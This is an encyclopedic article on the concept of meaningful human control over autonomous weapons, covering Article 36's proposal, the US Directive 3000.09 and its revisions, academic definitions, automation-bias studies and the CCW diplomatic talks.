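# Meaningful human control over autonomous weapons

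## How the phrase began and what Article 36 meant by it, 2012–2016

Meaningful human control is a proposed standard for weapons that can select and attack targets without human intervention. Article 36, a British non-governmental organisation working on weapons law and policy, proposed it in 2013. The standard requires a person to have real control over each attack, and merely approving what a machine suggests is not enough. Five months earlier, the US Department of Defense had adopted a different standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment". Governments have argued over the two wordings and several substitutes ever since.

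### Weapons, loops and the law

An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can identify, select and engage targets without further human intervention. Navies have used one such system, Phalanx, for decades. It is a gun system that defends warships against incoming missiles, and it can open fire when its sensors detect an object that matches a threat profile. Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) cites systems like this, along with munitions whose own sensors trigger them over a target, as proof that weapons that attack automatically are already in service.

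People in the field often describe the human role in terms of a loop, the cycle of finding a target, deciding to attack it and firing. With a person in the loop, the weapon attacks only what that person has selected. With a person on the loop, the weapon selects targets and fires by itself while someone watches and can stop it. With a person out of the loop, nobody supervises the weapon after activation. *Autonomous weapon systems, international law and meaningful human control*, an article from the Australian Army's research centre, credits Human Rights Watch with these terms and sets them beside three US classes: semi-autonomous, human-supervised autonomous and autonomous. A weapon's category can depend on how it is operated. A Phalanx gun has a person in the loop when it waits for a sailor's permission to fire, but at best a person on the loop when it is in automatic mode.

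International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, places three duties on anyone who attacks. Distinction means telling combatants from civilians and military objects from civilian ones. Proportionality forbids an attack whose expected harm to civilians is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. Precaution means taking feasible steps to reduce civilian harm. The Australian article notes that proportionality has no formula and depends on a soldier's judgement. It adds that this duty would be far harder for a machine to satisfy in a city than in an empty desert or under the sea.

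States discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. It has 128 parties and takes decisions by consensus, so a single party can block a result. The parties held their first meeting on autonomous weapons in May 2014.

### The US directive

Deputy Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter signed Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2012), on 21 November 2012. Its central sentence requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed to "allow" both the commander and the operator to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The word "allow" means that designers must make this judgement possible, but the sentence does not oblige anyone to exercise it over a given shot. A separate paragraph requires the people who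 authorise, direct or operate the weapons to act with "appropriate care" and within the law of war, applicable treaties, safety rules and their rules of engagement.

The more specific demands also fall mostly on designers and testers. A weapon has to work as expected in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. It has to finish an engagement in the time its commander and operator intended, or else break off or request further human input. A trained operator must be able to understand the interface, see the system's status and switch its functions on and off.

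The directive lets three uses go through ordinary procurement. The first is semi-autonomous weapons, including "fire and forget" missiles, which nobody steers after launch, as long as an operator chose the targets beforehand. The second is human-supervised weapons that defend crewed bases and vehicles against sudden or massed attack, though these may not select people as targets. The third is non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as some electronic jamming. Any other use, such as a weapon that hunts for targets by itself, needs the approval of three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The directive therefore bans no class of autonomous weapon. In urgent cases the Deputy Secretary can waive everything the three officials must check, including whether the design permits appropriate levels of judgement, except the legal review.

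The directive leaves open what counts as "appropriate". Its glossary has entries for "regression testing" and "state transition matrix" but none for "appropriate levels of human judgment". A person picking out each tank would fit the text, and so would a person switching on a ship's defences and watching. The words "human control" do occur in the 2012 glossary, which is odd given how the later argument went. Under its definition, a weapon counts as semi-autonomous only if a human keeps control over the decision to select targets.

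An administrative change in May 2017 updated titles and references. The one substantial revision so far took effect on 25 January 2023, and the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) keeps the central sentence almost word for word. Several things around it changed:

- A weapon must now stay within the geographic area its commander and operator intended, as well as the time.
- Relevant personnel must be able to audit and explain its technology and data sources, and any AI in it must follow the department's ethical principles of 2020.
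- A working group and a flowchart help officials decide which weapons need senior approval.
- Supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels against equipment no longer need that approval.
- A new definition of "specific target group" admits a particular formation of tanks and excludes a model of tank in general, which closes a loophole in the semi-autonomous class.
- The waiver clause no longer makes an exception for legal review, although another paragraph still obliges the armed services to carry one out.

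The definitions also now use "operator" instead of "human operator". The glossary defines an operator as a person, so the change is less alarming than it looks.

The department played down the revision. In its announcement, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, Garamone (2023) wrote that the directive's core "remains unchanged". Human Rights Watch (2023) also found no radical change and thought the policy an inadequate response to the dangers, while experts told Breaking Defense (2023) that the revision had made an unstructured review process usable without adding major new limits.

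On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive again and ordered yearly reviews after that, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego warned the defence secretary in a letter that hasty changes risked friendly fire and civilian deaths. That summer, Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* still gave January 2023 as the date of the last update. The 90 days ended on 3 September, so a newer version may already be in force.

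### A British promise and what was missing from it

Article 36 called for a ban on fully autonomous armed robots in March 2012, before the US directive existed. Its paper of April 2013 was aimed at British policy and does not discuss the directive. On 26 March 2013, Lord Astor of Hever, a defence minister, had told the House of Lords that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". Article 36 welcomed the promise but contrasted it with a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note.

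The note describes an uncrewed aircraft that searches an area for a type of target and reports what it finds to a supervisor, who authorises the attack. The ministry wrote that it would be "only a small technical step" to let the aircraft fire based on its own sensors, without consulting a human. It said this would be "entirely legal" if the controlling system properly assessed the principles of IHL.

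The contradiction is a little less stark than Article 36 made it seem. A government may consider a weapon lawful and still decide not to build it, and the same doctrine note stated that there was no current intention to develop systems without human intervention in the chain of command. However, that promise rested on policy alone, which a later minister could change.

Article 36's main complaint was that the minister's promise of human control meant nothing if setting some of a mission's parameters counted as control, since a human is expected to do that even for a fully autonomous weapon. It also cited weapons already in use. Lawful use of a ship's anti-missile system is said to depend on the operator understanding what triggers the sensor and limiting where and for how long it is active. British doctrine gave no guidance on which target indicators were good enough or how tightly an operator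 had to limit the area and time. Article 36 warned that without such standards, each new system could have a little less human control than the last while ministers kept repeating the same assurance.

Britain reviews new weapons for legality but does not publish the reviews. If human involvement is a condition for passing, the reviewers need to know what kind is required. Article 36 also doubted that they could do the job without a definition.

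Article 36 asked for a positive obligation in international law to keep every individual attack under meaningful human control. A ban on autonomous weapons would follow, since any system that could not meet the obligation would be unlawful. The government's position, which Foreign Office minister Alistair Burt had stated that March, was that existing IHL was sufficient and no ban was needed. Article 36 replied that if Britain thought such weapons were already illegal, it should say so and support a treaty that made this explicit. If Britain thought they were legal, Article 36 argued, then existing law did not secure the human control it had promised, and the case for a new rule was even stronger. The doctrine note's phrase "entirely legal" puts Britain in the second position, and Article 36 had the stronger argument on this point.

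Article 36's position rested on a view of what law is. The ministry had described proportionality as a problem that would be "difficult for a machine to solve", though one might do so within 15 years. Article 36 thought the problem had no solution, because nobody can state in advance when civilian harm becomes excessive. In its view, the rule works only because particular people make a moral judgement, are free to decide otherwise, and answer for their decision. Leaving that judgement to software would therefore change the nature of the rule, even if the software's answers were acceptable. This argument will not persuade someone who cares only about how many civilians die, and the paper offers no evidence on how machines and soldiers compare.

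The 2013 paper lists three minimum requirements for each attack. The first, information, requires the operator and those who plan the attack to know about the target area, why an object was identified as a target, the aims of the mission, and the weapon's immediate and longer-term effects in that place. A screen that shows only a marked target and a confidence score does not meet this requirement. The second, action, requires a human to take a positive step to start the attack, which excludes a weapon that attacks by default unless somebody vetoes it. The third, accountability, requires the people who assess the information and carry out the attack to answer for the outcome. An attack may include several target objects, but according to the paper, control stops being meaningful once a system carries out a series of attacks that each need fresh thought about target, context and effects.

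By November 2014 British ministers were using the phrase, calling it "an emergent concept" they were helping to define. They added that in British operations a human assessed every target and authorised every weapon release, and that a human also acquired every target except with a few defensive systems such as Phalanx. Article 36's *Roundtable meeting ahead of the CCW meeting on ‘lethal autonomous weapons systems’* (2015) focused on the word "release". If a commander designates a group of military vehicles and authorises the launch, the ministers' statement does not rule out the weapon then choosing which vehicles to hit or deciding for itself what to strike.

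### Why "meaningful"

Article 36 gave its fullest statement of what it meant in *Key elements of meaningful human control*, a background paper by its managing partner, Richard Moyes, for a CCW expert meeting in April 2016. Moyes drew on work with the scholar Heather Roff under a grant to Arizona State University. He derives the standard from two premises. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control. The second is that a person who presses a "fire" button because a computer indicates it, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", does not exercise control in any substantive sense. He concludes that there must be some human control and that it must reach a threshold, which he calls "meaningful".

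Moyes admits that the phrase is little more than a name. He writes that "appropriate", "effective", "sufficient" or "necessary" would also serve in place of "meaningful", and that each would be just as vague until states worked out what the control consists of. He prefers "meaningful" because it is broad, does not tie the standard to context as "appropriate" does or to outcomes as "effective" and "sufficient" do, and suggests human meaning rather than something technical or bureaucratic.

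Since "meaningful" is admittedly a placeholder, criticizing it as undefined misses the point. But a commander cannot tell from the phrase alone what to do, and a state can endorse it without accepting anything in particular. The positions of Article 36 and the Pentagon also differ less in the choice between "meaningful" and "appropriate" than in the rest of each sentence. The Pentagon calls for judgement over "the use of force", at whatever level suits the weapon, while Article 36 calls for control over "individual attacks", which specifies that the control must apply to each attack.

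### The attack as the unit of control

Moyes takes that unit from IHL. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions addresses its rules on precautions to those who "plan or decide upon an attack", and he argues that these can only be people. They must verify the objective, weigh the expected military advantage against civilian harm in the circumstances at the time, and cancel or suspend the attack if it turns out to be unlawful. A machine runs a process whose results a commander has tried to foresee; it does not apply these rules. Moyes concludes that a machine may not go from one attack to the next without a new human judgement, and may not choose its own military objective.

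Much then depends on how large an attack can be. One attack may involve many shots at many objects, and the law sets no upper bound. Moyes fears that autonomy will stretch the term until a commander makes a single legal judgement for what is really a campaign. An operation could then look acceptable on its overall forecast while including strikes that would be illegal if judged individually. By contrast, the Australian article argues that commanders usually deal with precautions when they plan an overall attack, and that an assessment at that stage is enough as long as the planning assumptions hold for the whole deployment. Both sides accept that a human must judge, but they disagree about how much one judgement can cover. The article's condition meets much of Moyes's concern, because planning assumptions can become outdated during a deployment.

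His four key elements describe what the person needs. One of them, predictable, reliable and transparent technology, is the designer's responsibility. The weapon must respond in expected ways, seldom fail, and fail safely when it does, and the people who use it in practice must be able to understand how it works. A weapon whose users cannot anticipate its behaviour fails this requirement before anyone deploys it.

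The commander needs accurate information about the outcome sought, the technology and the place where it will be used. This includes the target profile, meaning the kinds of object the weapon will treat as a target whether or not the commander intends them. The commander must also know whether civilians are present and what warhead the weapon carries, because a large explosive with a wide blast endangers bystanders whom a narrow projectile would not. A commander who knows only that a weapon has passed its tests cannot meet this element.

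The element requiring timely human judgement and action, with the potential for timely intervention, rules out launching a weapon on old information. It may also rule out weapons that operate for long periods and that nobody can call off. The last element, accountability, now extends beyond the commander to the organisations that produce and maintain the weapon and supply the information, so that a commander does not take all the blame for a software fault.

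Limits on area and duration follow from the second and third elements. Moyes argues that predictability depends partly on the machine but mostly on how it interacts with its surroundings. A commander knows less about a large area than a small one, and less about the next ten hours than the next ten minutes. People and vehicles come and go unexpectedly, and the commander's own intentions may change after launch. So in surroundings of equal complexity, a wider area or a longer period always means less control. A weapon at sea may cover a larger area than one on land with the same degree of control, because the sea is a simpler environment.

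The Pentagon's 2023 text also limits time and area, but it bases both limits on what the commander and operator intend. A commander who intends a week-long search of a whole province meets that test if the weapon stays within the week and the province. Moyes's reasoning favors smaller attacks whatever the commander intends.

He does not say how small. In his example, a weapon that strikes a group of armoured vehicles one by one might be reasonable within a bounded area the commander knows. If the same vehicles are spread over more and more ground, at some point the commander knows too little for any legal assessment to be reasonable. Moyes concedes that neither existing law nor the four elements locate that point, and he wanted the states meeting in Geneva to do it. He proposed that they define lethal autonomous weapons as systems with elements of autonomy and "without the necessary forms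 of human control", so that they would have to settle what control was necessary before they could settle what the weapons were.

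## Academic definitions and the charge of vagueness, from 2014 on

Article 36 asked for human control over each attack, but many people who adopted its phrase left out the reference to each attack. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, noted this omission in *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014). It listed three things a human might have to control: the weapon, its critical functions, or each attack. The Red Cross had described the critical functions as acquiring, tracking, selecting and attacking targets.

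Who has to provide human control depends on what is being controlled. A designer can provide control over a weapon by making it reliable and predictable, without anyone having to look at a target. Control over critical functions may require an operator to take part in choosing targets and firing, or at least to supervise. Control over an attack requires a commander to judge a particular target in its surroundings. UNIDIR thought each reading could be valid and asked only that speakers make clear which one they meant.

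### Learning from older weapons

Horowitz and Scharre (2015) tried to derive a definition from weapons that soldiers already use. Their paper, *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, was a primer for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Their example of control that is not meaningful, similar to Moyes's "fire" button, is a person who sits in a room and presses a button to fire a weapon whenever a light bulb goes on.

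Modern combat often looks closer to this than one might expect. A fighter pilot who shoots at an aircraft beyond visual range may have seconds to decide, gets all the relevant information from sensors and computers, and leaves a computer to guide the missile. At least 30 countries own defensive systems that fire at incoming missiles, rockets or aircraft while a person supervises. That person controls the system by setting its rules of engagement, switching it on and turning it off when conditions change. Horowitz and Scharre considered human control meaningful in all these cases, and took three components from them:

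- Operators make informed, conscious decisions about the use of weapons.
- Operators know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that what they do is lawful.
- Designers and testers make the weapon controllable, and operators have the training to control it.

No single person has to know everything, so a pilot can rely on the lawyers and planners who approved a target, and each of them is responsible for their own part. The last component resembles the duties that the Pentagon's directive places on designers.

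Horowitz and Scharre warned against any standard that widely accepted weapons would fail, because states would reject it and it would not identify what is new about autonomy. They had in mind the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which in 2014 wanted commanders to have "full contextual and situational awareness" of the target area and a means of quickly aborting an attack. Catapult crews never had such awareness, and nobody can call back a thrown rock, so both weapons would fail this standard. Horowitz and Scharre preferred Article 36's more modest demand for "adequate" information.

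This is a good objection to the committee's wording, but existing practice is an unreliable baseline. The primer itself cites the American Patriot air defence system, which shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003 and killed their crews, as a real example of an accident for which perhaps nobody would be held responsible. Soldiers may accept a weapon for decades without controlling it well. The primer also leaves open whether control belongs in the rules of engagement, in the order for a particular attack or in the weapon's design. It specifies what a commander needs to know, but not how often she has to check that this information is still true.

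### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the Delft philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treated control as a question about moral responsibility. They borrowed John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of how people can be responsible for their actions even if those actions have ordinary causes. The theory relies on "guidance control", which has two parts. First, the process that leads to an action must respond to reasons, so that a strong reason to act differently would change the action in a fair range of circumstances. An agoraphobic who sees someone in need of help outside but cannot leave the house lacks this responsiveness. Second, the process must be the person's own. Someone who knowingly settles an important matter by tossing a coin has adopted that method and cannot blame the coin for the result.

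Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven applied both parts to a larger process involving people, software and weapons. Responsiveness to reasons became the tracking condition, which requires the system's behaviour to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. They made this condition more precise using Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. For example, a commander might be someone who would hold fire if there were children at the target. A system tracks the presence of children if it would detect any who were there and would report none if there were none. To meet the condition, it must also act on what it detects.

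The word "would" makes this test demanding, because a record of correct answers is not enough to pass it. One image classifier learned to tell wolves from huskies, apparently without error, by checking for snow in the background. It would have labeled a husky in the snow as a wolf. A targeting system could have an excellent test record and still fail to track civilians for the same reason.

Fischer and Ravizza's requirement of ownership became the tracing condition. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must be able to understand both what it can do and what effects it may have, and that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. The condition is not met if programmers know a weapon's limits but think its use is the commander's business, while the commander accepts responsibility but overrates the weapon. Together they have the required understanding,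 but no one person has all of it, so nobody is properly responsible when the weapon kills the wrong people.

On this account, an operator in the loop is not sufficient for control. The operator may just be pressing a button when a light goes on, may influence only an unimportant part of the process, or may have no time to respond sensibly. An operator in the loop is not necessary either. A commander who understands a weapon and confines it to places where it will behave as she would want can meet both of the account's conditions without approving each shot. This conflicts with Article 36 and the scholar Peter Asaro, who require a human decision for each attack. In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026) has since argued similarly about national security, holding that how far humans control a process matters more than their position relative to a decision.

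The philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven rejected Roorda's argument that humans keep control as long as commanders follow NATO's targeting procedures. They replied that a procedure can require a commander to assess an autonomous weapon's accuracy, legal compliance and vulnerability to hacking without making her able to do so. They judged that the robots of 2018 could not track what the law requires in an unstructured environment, but thought that later ones might in suitable operations.

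They suggested to designers that changing a machine's surroundings can work as well as improving the machine. For example, a self-driving car that handles cyclists badly can have a separate lane. Later design proposals published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute take a similar approach to weapons, allowing armed land robots on open battlefields but banning them in cities. The proposals also recommend building the machine as a teammate that shares out tasks as the situation changes, since constant supervision leaves a human with the dull job of failsafe. Engineers can turn the ban on cities into a testable requirement much more easily than they can specify good teamwork.

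Verification is the weak point of this approach. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require a system to respond to moral reasons "demonstrably and verifiably", but they don't specify how reliable the response has to be. Tracking also concerns what a system would do in situations that have not occurred, and testers can try only some of these. UNIDIR had already noted that test conditions may differ from those in which a weapon is used. Tracing depends partly on whether a commander understands a machine and feels responsible for it, and a signed form does not prove either. The concepts were also ambiguous, and Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, tried to resolve an ambiguity in them so that designers could apply them.

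### A hypothetical case: the radar beside the hospital

Suppose a commander launches a loitering munition, which circles over an area until it detects a target and then dives onto it. She sets it to search 100 square kilometres for enemy radars for two hours. It recognises only radar signals. At launch, every radar she knows of is far from civilians. An hour later the enemy parks a mobile radar beside a hospital and switches it on, and the munition attacks the radar. UNIDIR cited a real loitering munition already in service, the Harpy, as a weapon that operates without human approval of specific targets.

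The Pentagon's standard could permit this mission, since the weapon stays within the area and time the commander intended and "appropriate" has no fixed meaning. Article 36 would probably object because, although one attack may include several radars, a radar beside a hospital requires a new judgment about the target and the likely harm, and nobody makes that judgment. If the radars are far apart, the mission may fail Article 36's test even if none of them has moved.

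The mission could well meet Horowitz and Scharre's definition. The commander made a conscious decision, had information that made the attack look lawful, and knew how the weapon worked. They do not require her to be able to call the weapon back. But her information may not have been sufficient. If she knew that the enemy often moved its radars and that there was a hospital in the area, a picture taken at launch was a poor basis for a two-hour mission.

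The munition fails the tracking condition even if the radar never moves. It would have struck beside the hospital if a radar had been there, so it was not responding to the commander's reasons for sparing the patients. The tracing condition is easier to satisfy. The commander meets it if she understood that the munition could not recognise a hospital and that she would be responsible for whatever it hit. If she thought it could recognise one, she fails the condition, and there is a responsibility gap unless somebody else meets it.

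Oddly, a commander who knows about the hospital and does not care may have meaningful control when the careful commander does not. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a weapon used for a deliberately unlawful attack can satisfy both conditions, because it does what its user wants and the user is clearly to blame. This is consistent with their view that control is necessary for acceptable conduct but does not guarantee it. Still, a treaty that relied on tracking and tracing alone would do little to protect the patients.

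Most of the disagreement is about timing. Horowitz and Scharre can assess the decision at launch, Article 36 wants another decision after circumstances change, and tracking depends on how the weapon would respond in circumstances that may never arise. A radio link for cancelling the attack would help meet Article 36's demand and the tracking condition, but only if somebody learns about the radar in time to cancel.

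### How damaging is the vagueness?

In *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"*, Crootof (2016) imagined three states that all support the phrase. State X thinks it requires a human to approve each of a weapon's actions, State Y thinks a human only needs to be able to veto them, and State Z thinks the original programming supplies enough control. A treaty containing only the phrase would let all three carry on as before. More detailed definitions help less than they seem to, because states can still argue about what counts as an "informed" decision or "sufficient" information. Some commentators had nonetheless concluded from the lack of opposition that the principle was already customary law, which would bind every state to a rule whose content states had not agreed on.

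The phrase may also be redundant. The Modern War Institute's *What Is Meaningful Human Control, Anyway?* objects that one set of proposed elements repeats attackers' existing legal duty to gather information about the target, the place and the weapon's effects. Meaningful human control adds little if it only requires what IHL already does. Supporters who want it to require more have to explain how much more, and why a weapon that could obey all the existing rules should still be illegal.

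Ekelhof's *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (2019) made the most practical version of the complaint, that "nobody knows what the concept actually means in practice". She had already described a routine airstrike in *Autonomous weapons* (2018), a post on the International Committee of the Red Cross's blog that drew on interviews and conversations with more than 50 practitioners. An F-16 pilot has orders to bomb a military compound with satellite-guided bombs, at night, in cloud and heavy rain. Other people have already chosen the target, estimated the harm to civilians and recommended the weapon. The pilot flies within range, the bomb's computer suggests when to release it, and the pilot presses the switch. The pilot probably never sees the compound, and never analyses whether the attack is legal.

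An ordinary strike from a crewed aircraft may lack meaningful control if such control requires an informed judgement by whoever releases the weapon. But if the pilot's trust in superiors and computers is enough, it may also be acceptable to press a button when a computer gives the cue. Ekelhof addressed this problem by treating control as distributed among the many people who set objectives, approve targets and plan the strike, and by asking whether the military organisation as a whole controls the critical decisions. She feared that rules based on a false picture of targeting could weaken existing law.

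Her approach raises useful questions about the radar, such as who looked for hospitals in the search area, who would notice that a radar had moved, and whether that person could reach anyone able to stop the munition. But distributed control can also produce the situation that the tracing condition is meant to exclude, in which everyone makes part of the decision and nobody understands all of it.

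Defenders of the phrase reply that law often works with undefined terms. UNIDIR pointed to "unnecessary suffering" and "indiscriminate effects", and proportionality has no formula either. Commanders, military lawyers and courts give such terms content by applying them. Crootof thought the imprecision could even be an advantage, since states find it easier to agree on a broad principle first, and a flexible term can rule out extreme weapons while adapting to new ones. But she wanted a firm rule that no interpretation of human control should override distinction, proportionality or precautions, or expose soldiers and civilians to more danger. If the only alternative to the loitering munition were a crewed raid with bigger and less accurate bombs, she would reject a reading that forced the commander to choose the raid.

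The reply shows that a vague term can be law, but not that this one will become clear in time to be useful. In Crootof's own example, a general term did not settle the dispute. Campaigners argued that anti-personnel landmines were already illegal because they were inherently indiscriminate, and the United States answered that mines which destroy or deactivate themselves were not. Practice also clarifies a rule only if others can see it, and Britain, for one, keeps its weapons reviews secret. A term that acquires its meaning slowly is least useful to designers, who must decide long before anyone fires a weapon what its operator can see and stop. Crootof acknowledged, citing the engineers Marc Canellas and Rachel Haga, that design work would need much more precision.

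She also denied that the phrase would solve the problem of accountability. A well-informed operator might deploy a well-tested weapon that then unexpectedly does what would otherwise be a war crime. International criminal law requires wilful action, so nobody would be guilty. She proposed a system of "war torts", under which states would be liable and victims could receive compensation.

### Whether approval amounts to control

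The safety of State X's reading depends on the human's willingness to disagree with the machine, though it looks like the safest reading because a human has to approve everything. Psychologists call the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough scrutiny automation bias. They call the opposite error, rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine, algorithm aversion.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries including the United States, China and Russia. The survey dates from 2022, and a journal published the study in 2024. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds, they did ten more under time pressure, with parts of the aircraft hidden. In most rounds they then received advice, described as coming from either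 an algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomised whether the advice was right and whether participants were told that the adviser had been tested extensively or was still being tested.

People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers after an algorithm's advice about 20% of the time. The rate was 25% among those with somewhat more background and 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn concluded that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. But the figures include changes that were sensible because the advice was right. Participants also averaged only 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, barely better than guessing, so many had good reason to want help.

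In a follow-up study, *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. Cadets are closer than the general public to the people who would use such systems. The study compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were also aged 25 or under and had attended university. In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the algorithm's advice 3.9% of the time, compared with 9.0% for the comparison group. Those percentages include rounds in which the advice was correct. When it was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% and 18.2%, after adjustment for factors such as age, AI background and skill in the practice rounds.

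The cadets did no better at accepting good advice. According to the study, both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds. That figure probably overstates distrust. The totals match the number of all easier rounds with AI advice, so they seem to include people who had the right answer from the start and had nothing to change. Kahn and colleagues caution that the measure cannot separate distrust of the algorithm from confidence in one's own answer.

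They tentatively attribute the cadets' advantage to military education and training with AI. They also count it as good calibration that cadets changed their answers more often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested (8.5% of the time, against 4.6%). In this experiment, however, the description was unrelated to whether the advice was correct. An operator who trusts a weapon because it is certified could make the same mistake.

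Operators can trust automated systems too much or too little. Horowitz and Kahn blame the Patriot accidents of 2003 partly on an organisation that relied on automated settings by default. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser Vincennes made the final decision to shoot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the crew had rejected their combat system's correct identification of it as civilian.

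The West Point result is encouraging for militaries that train their officers well, but the cadets spent only a few minutes looking at aircraft pictures, with no lives at stake. Half of the types of advice they could receive were also wrong, whereas a fielded system would be right far more often. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people make more automation-bias errors when a machine is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. An operator who has approved hundreds of correct recommendations may therefore be the least likely to notice the radar beside the hospital.

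## Human control in the UN weapons talks, 2014–2025

Diplomats adopted the language of human control quickly. At least nine states referred to it at the first CCW expert meeting in May 2014, and at least 27 did in 2015, according to *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016), a memorandum to CCW delegates from Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic. The speakers usually called this control meaningful, appropriate or effective, and at least 18 states asked for more discussion of the concept. The Czech delegation said that a decision to end somebody's life must remain under meaningful human control, and that the "challenging part" was to establish what this would entail.

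In 2016 the parties set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which first met in November 2017, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. The GGE uses the term "lethal autonomous weapons systems", or LAWS.

### The guiding principles of 2019

The GGE drafted ten "possible" guiding principles in 2018. A year later it dropped the word "possible" and added an eleventh, on human-machine interaction, as SIPRI, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, has recorded. The treaty's parties adopted all eleven in November 2019. Three of them deal with the human role:

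- Principle (b) keeps humans responsible for decisions on the use of weapons, since accountability cannot pass to machines.
- Principle (c), the late addition, expects human-machine interaction to ensure that the use of these weapons complies with international law. The interaction may take "various forms" at various stages of a weapon's life, and its extent depends on factors such as the operational context.
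- Principle (d) calls for accountability under international law, including by operating weapons within "a responsible chain of human command and control".

The last of these contains the only use of the word "control" in the eleven principles, where it refers to a military hierarchy. The principles include neither "meaningful human control" nor the American phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment".

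A commander with a lawful chain of command could accept all three principles without changing anything. In Article 36's *Critical Commentary on the “Guiding Principles”* (2019), Richard Moyes called principle (c) useful "only as a placeholder". He pointed out that "operational context" might mean a particular mission, or merely that the weapon will be used at sea. He also thought principle (d) missed the problem that a military can hold a commander accountable for a weapon it has authorised to act so freely that she cannot reasonably be responsible for the result.

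### Control or judgement

The United States had already objected to the word "control". Its 2018 working paper for the GGE, *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies*, distinguished control over a weapon from judgement over the use of force. According to the paper, an operator might control every aspect of a weapon yet exercise little judgement if he only pressed a button "reflexively" to approve the strikes it recommended. Article 36 had used almost the same example to argue for meaningful human control. Both sides considered such an operator inadequate but disagreed about whether "control" or "judgement" was the right word to rule him out.

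The paper also argued that taking control away from people can serve their intentions better. The US Air Force has a system that takes control of an aircraft that is about to hit the ground, then returns control to the pilot. Phalanx and Patriot shoot at incoming missiles faster and more accurately than a gunner could. Some anti-radar missiles and artillery shells find targets of a programmed type by themselves. The officials argued that such "smart" weapons had increased states' control over the use of force.

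The United States' own test was whether a weapon carries out the intentions of its commander and operator. A commander could meet it by confining a weapon to an area that is itself a military objective, such as an enemy headquarters, or by using sensors that detect a signal civilians do not normally emit, as a loitering munition that hunts for radars does. *US Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020) also discusses using autonomous functions to engage specific targets that the commander did not know about when the weapon was activated.

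This test is stricter than it first appears, because under US policy an attack on an authorised target can be "unintended" if the facts change significantly before the weapon strikes, for example through a ceasefire. A radar moving next to a hospital might well count as such a change. However, the paper relies on the Pentagon directive's time limit for engagements, which does not require anyone to keep checking where the radars are.

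Human Rights Watch and IHRC wanted control over the selection and engagement of targets in each attack. They argued that telling a fighter from a civilian can depend on tone of voice and body language, and that empathy can stop a person from killing. They also feared an accountability gap, because a commander who could neither prevent nor punish a robot's actions would usually escape criminal liability for them. The American officials denied that any gap existed, arguing that people remain responsible for their decisions to use force whatever weapon they choose. That answer covers the decision to launch but is less convincing for a strike that nobody foresaw.

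The two sides also read the history of arms control differently. The American paper said that past treaties had set no broadly applicable standard for how people control weapons, and it called control a useful means of obeying the law, not an end in itself. The memorandum cited a 1907 Hague convention under which drifting contact mines must become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them loses control of them. It also cited the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty, which bans anti-personnel mines that the victim sets off but allows those that a soldier detonates remotely. These treaties show that states have restricted weapons because nobody controlled them, but they do not set a general standard. The 1907 rule allows up to an hour without control, so it works more like a time limit than a requirement for a human decision about each ship.

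Human Rights Watch and IHRC conceded that "appropriate human judgment" seemed to aim at the same idea as their own phrase. They preferred "control" because it was more likely to give people the power to reverse a machine's decision about a particular attack. Israel had told the CCW in 2014 that a new requirement was unnecessary because militaries already build appropriate human judgement into the design, testing and deployment of weapons. If judgement at those stages is enough, people could finish exercising it before an attack begins, and a weapon that nobody can stop might be acceptable.

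The American officials associated "control" with manual operation. A rule based on control could count against a weapon that aims better than a person, yet accept an operator who approves every strike without thinking. The officials also cared about the adjective, calling "appropriate" a flexible term and writing that less human involvement might sometimes be more appropriate. That term allows human involvement at the moment of firing to fall to zero, whereas "meaningful" suggests a minimum that applies everywhere.

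### The British formula

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) used a broader term than "control", requiring "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This could mean supervising a system in real time or controlling it by setting its operational parameters. The ministry gave the example of a ship whose defences may have to fire at incoming hypersonic weapons before a human could react.

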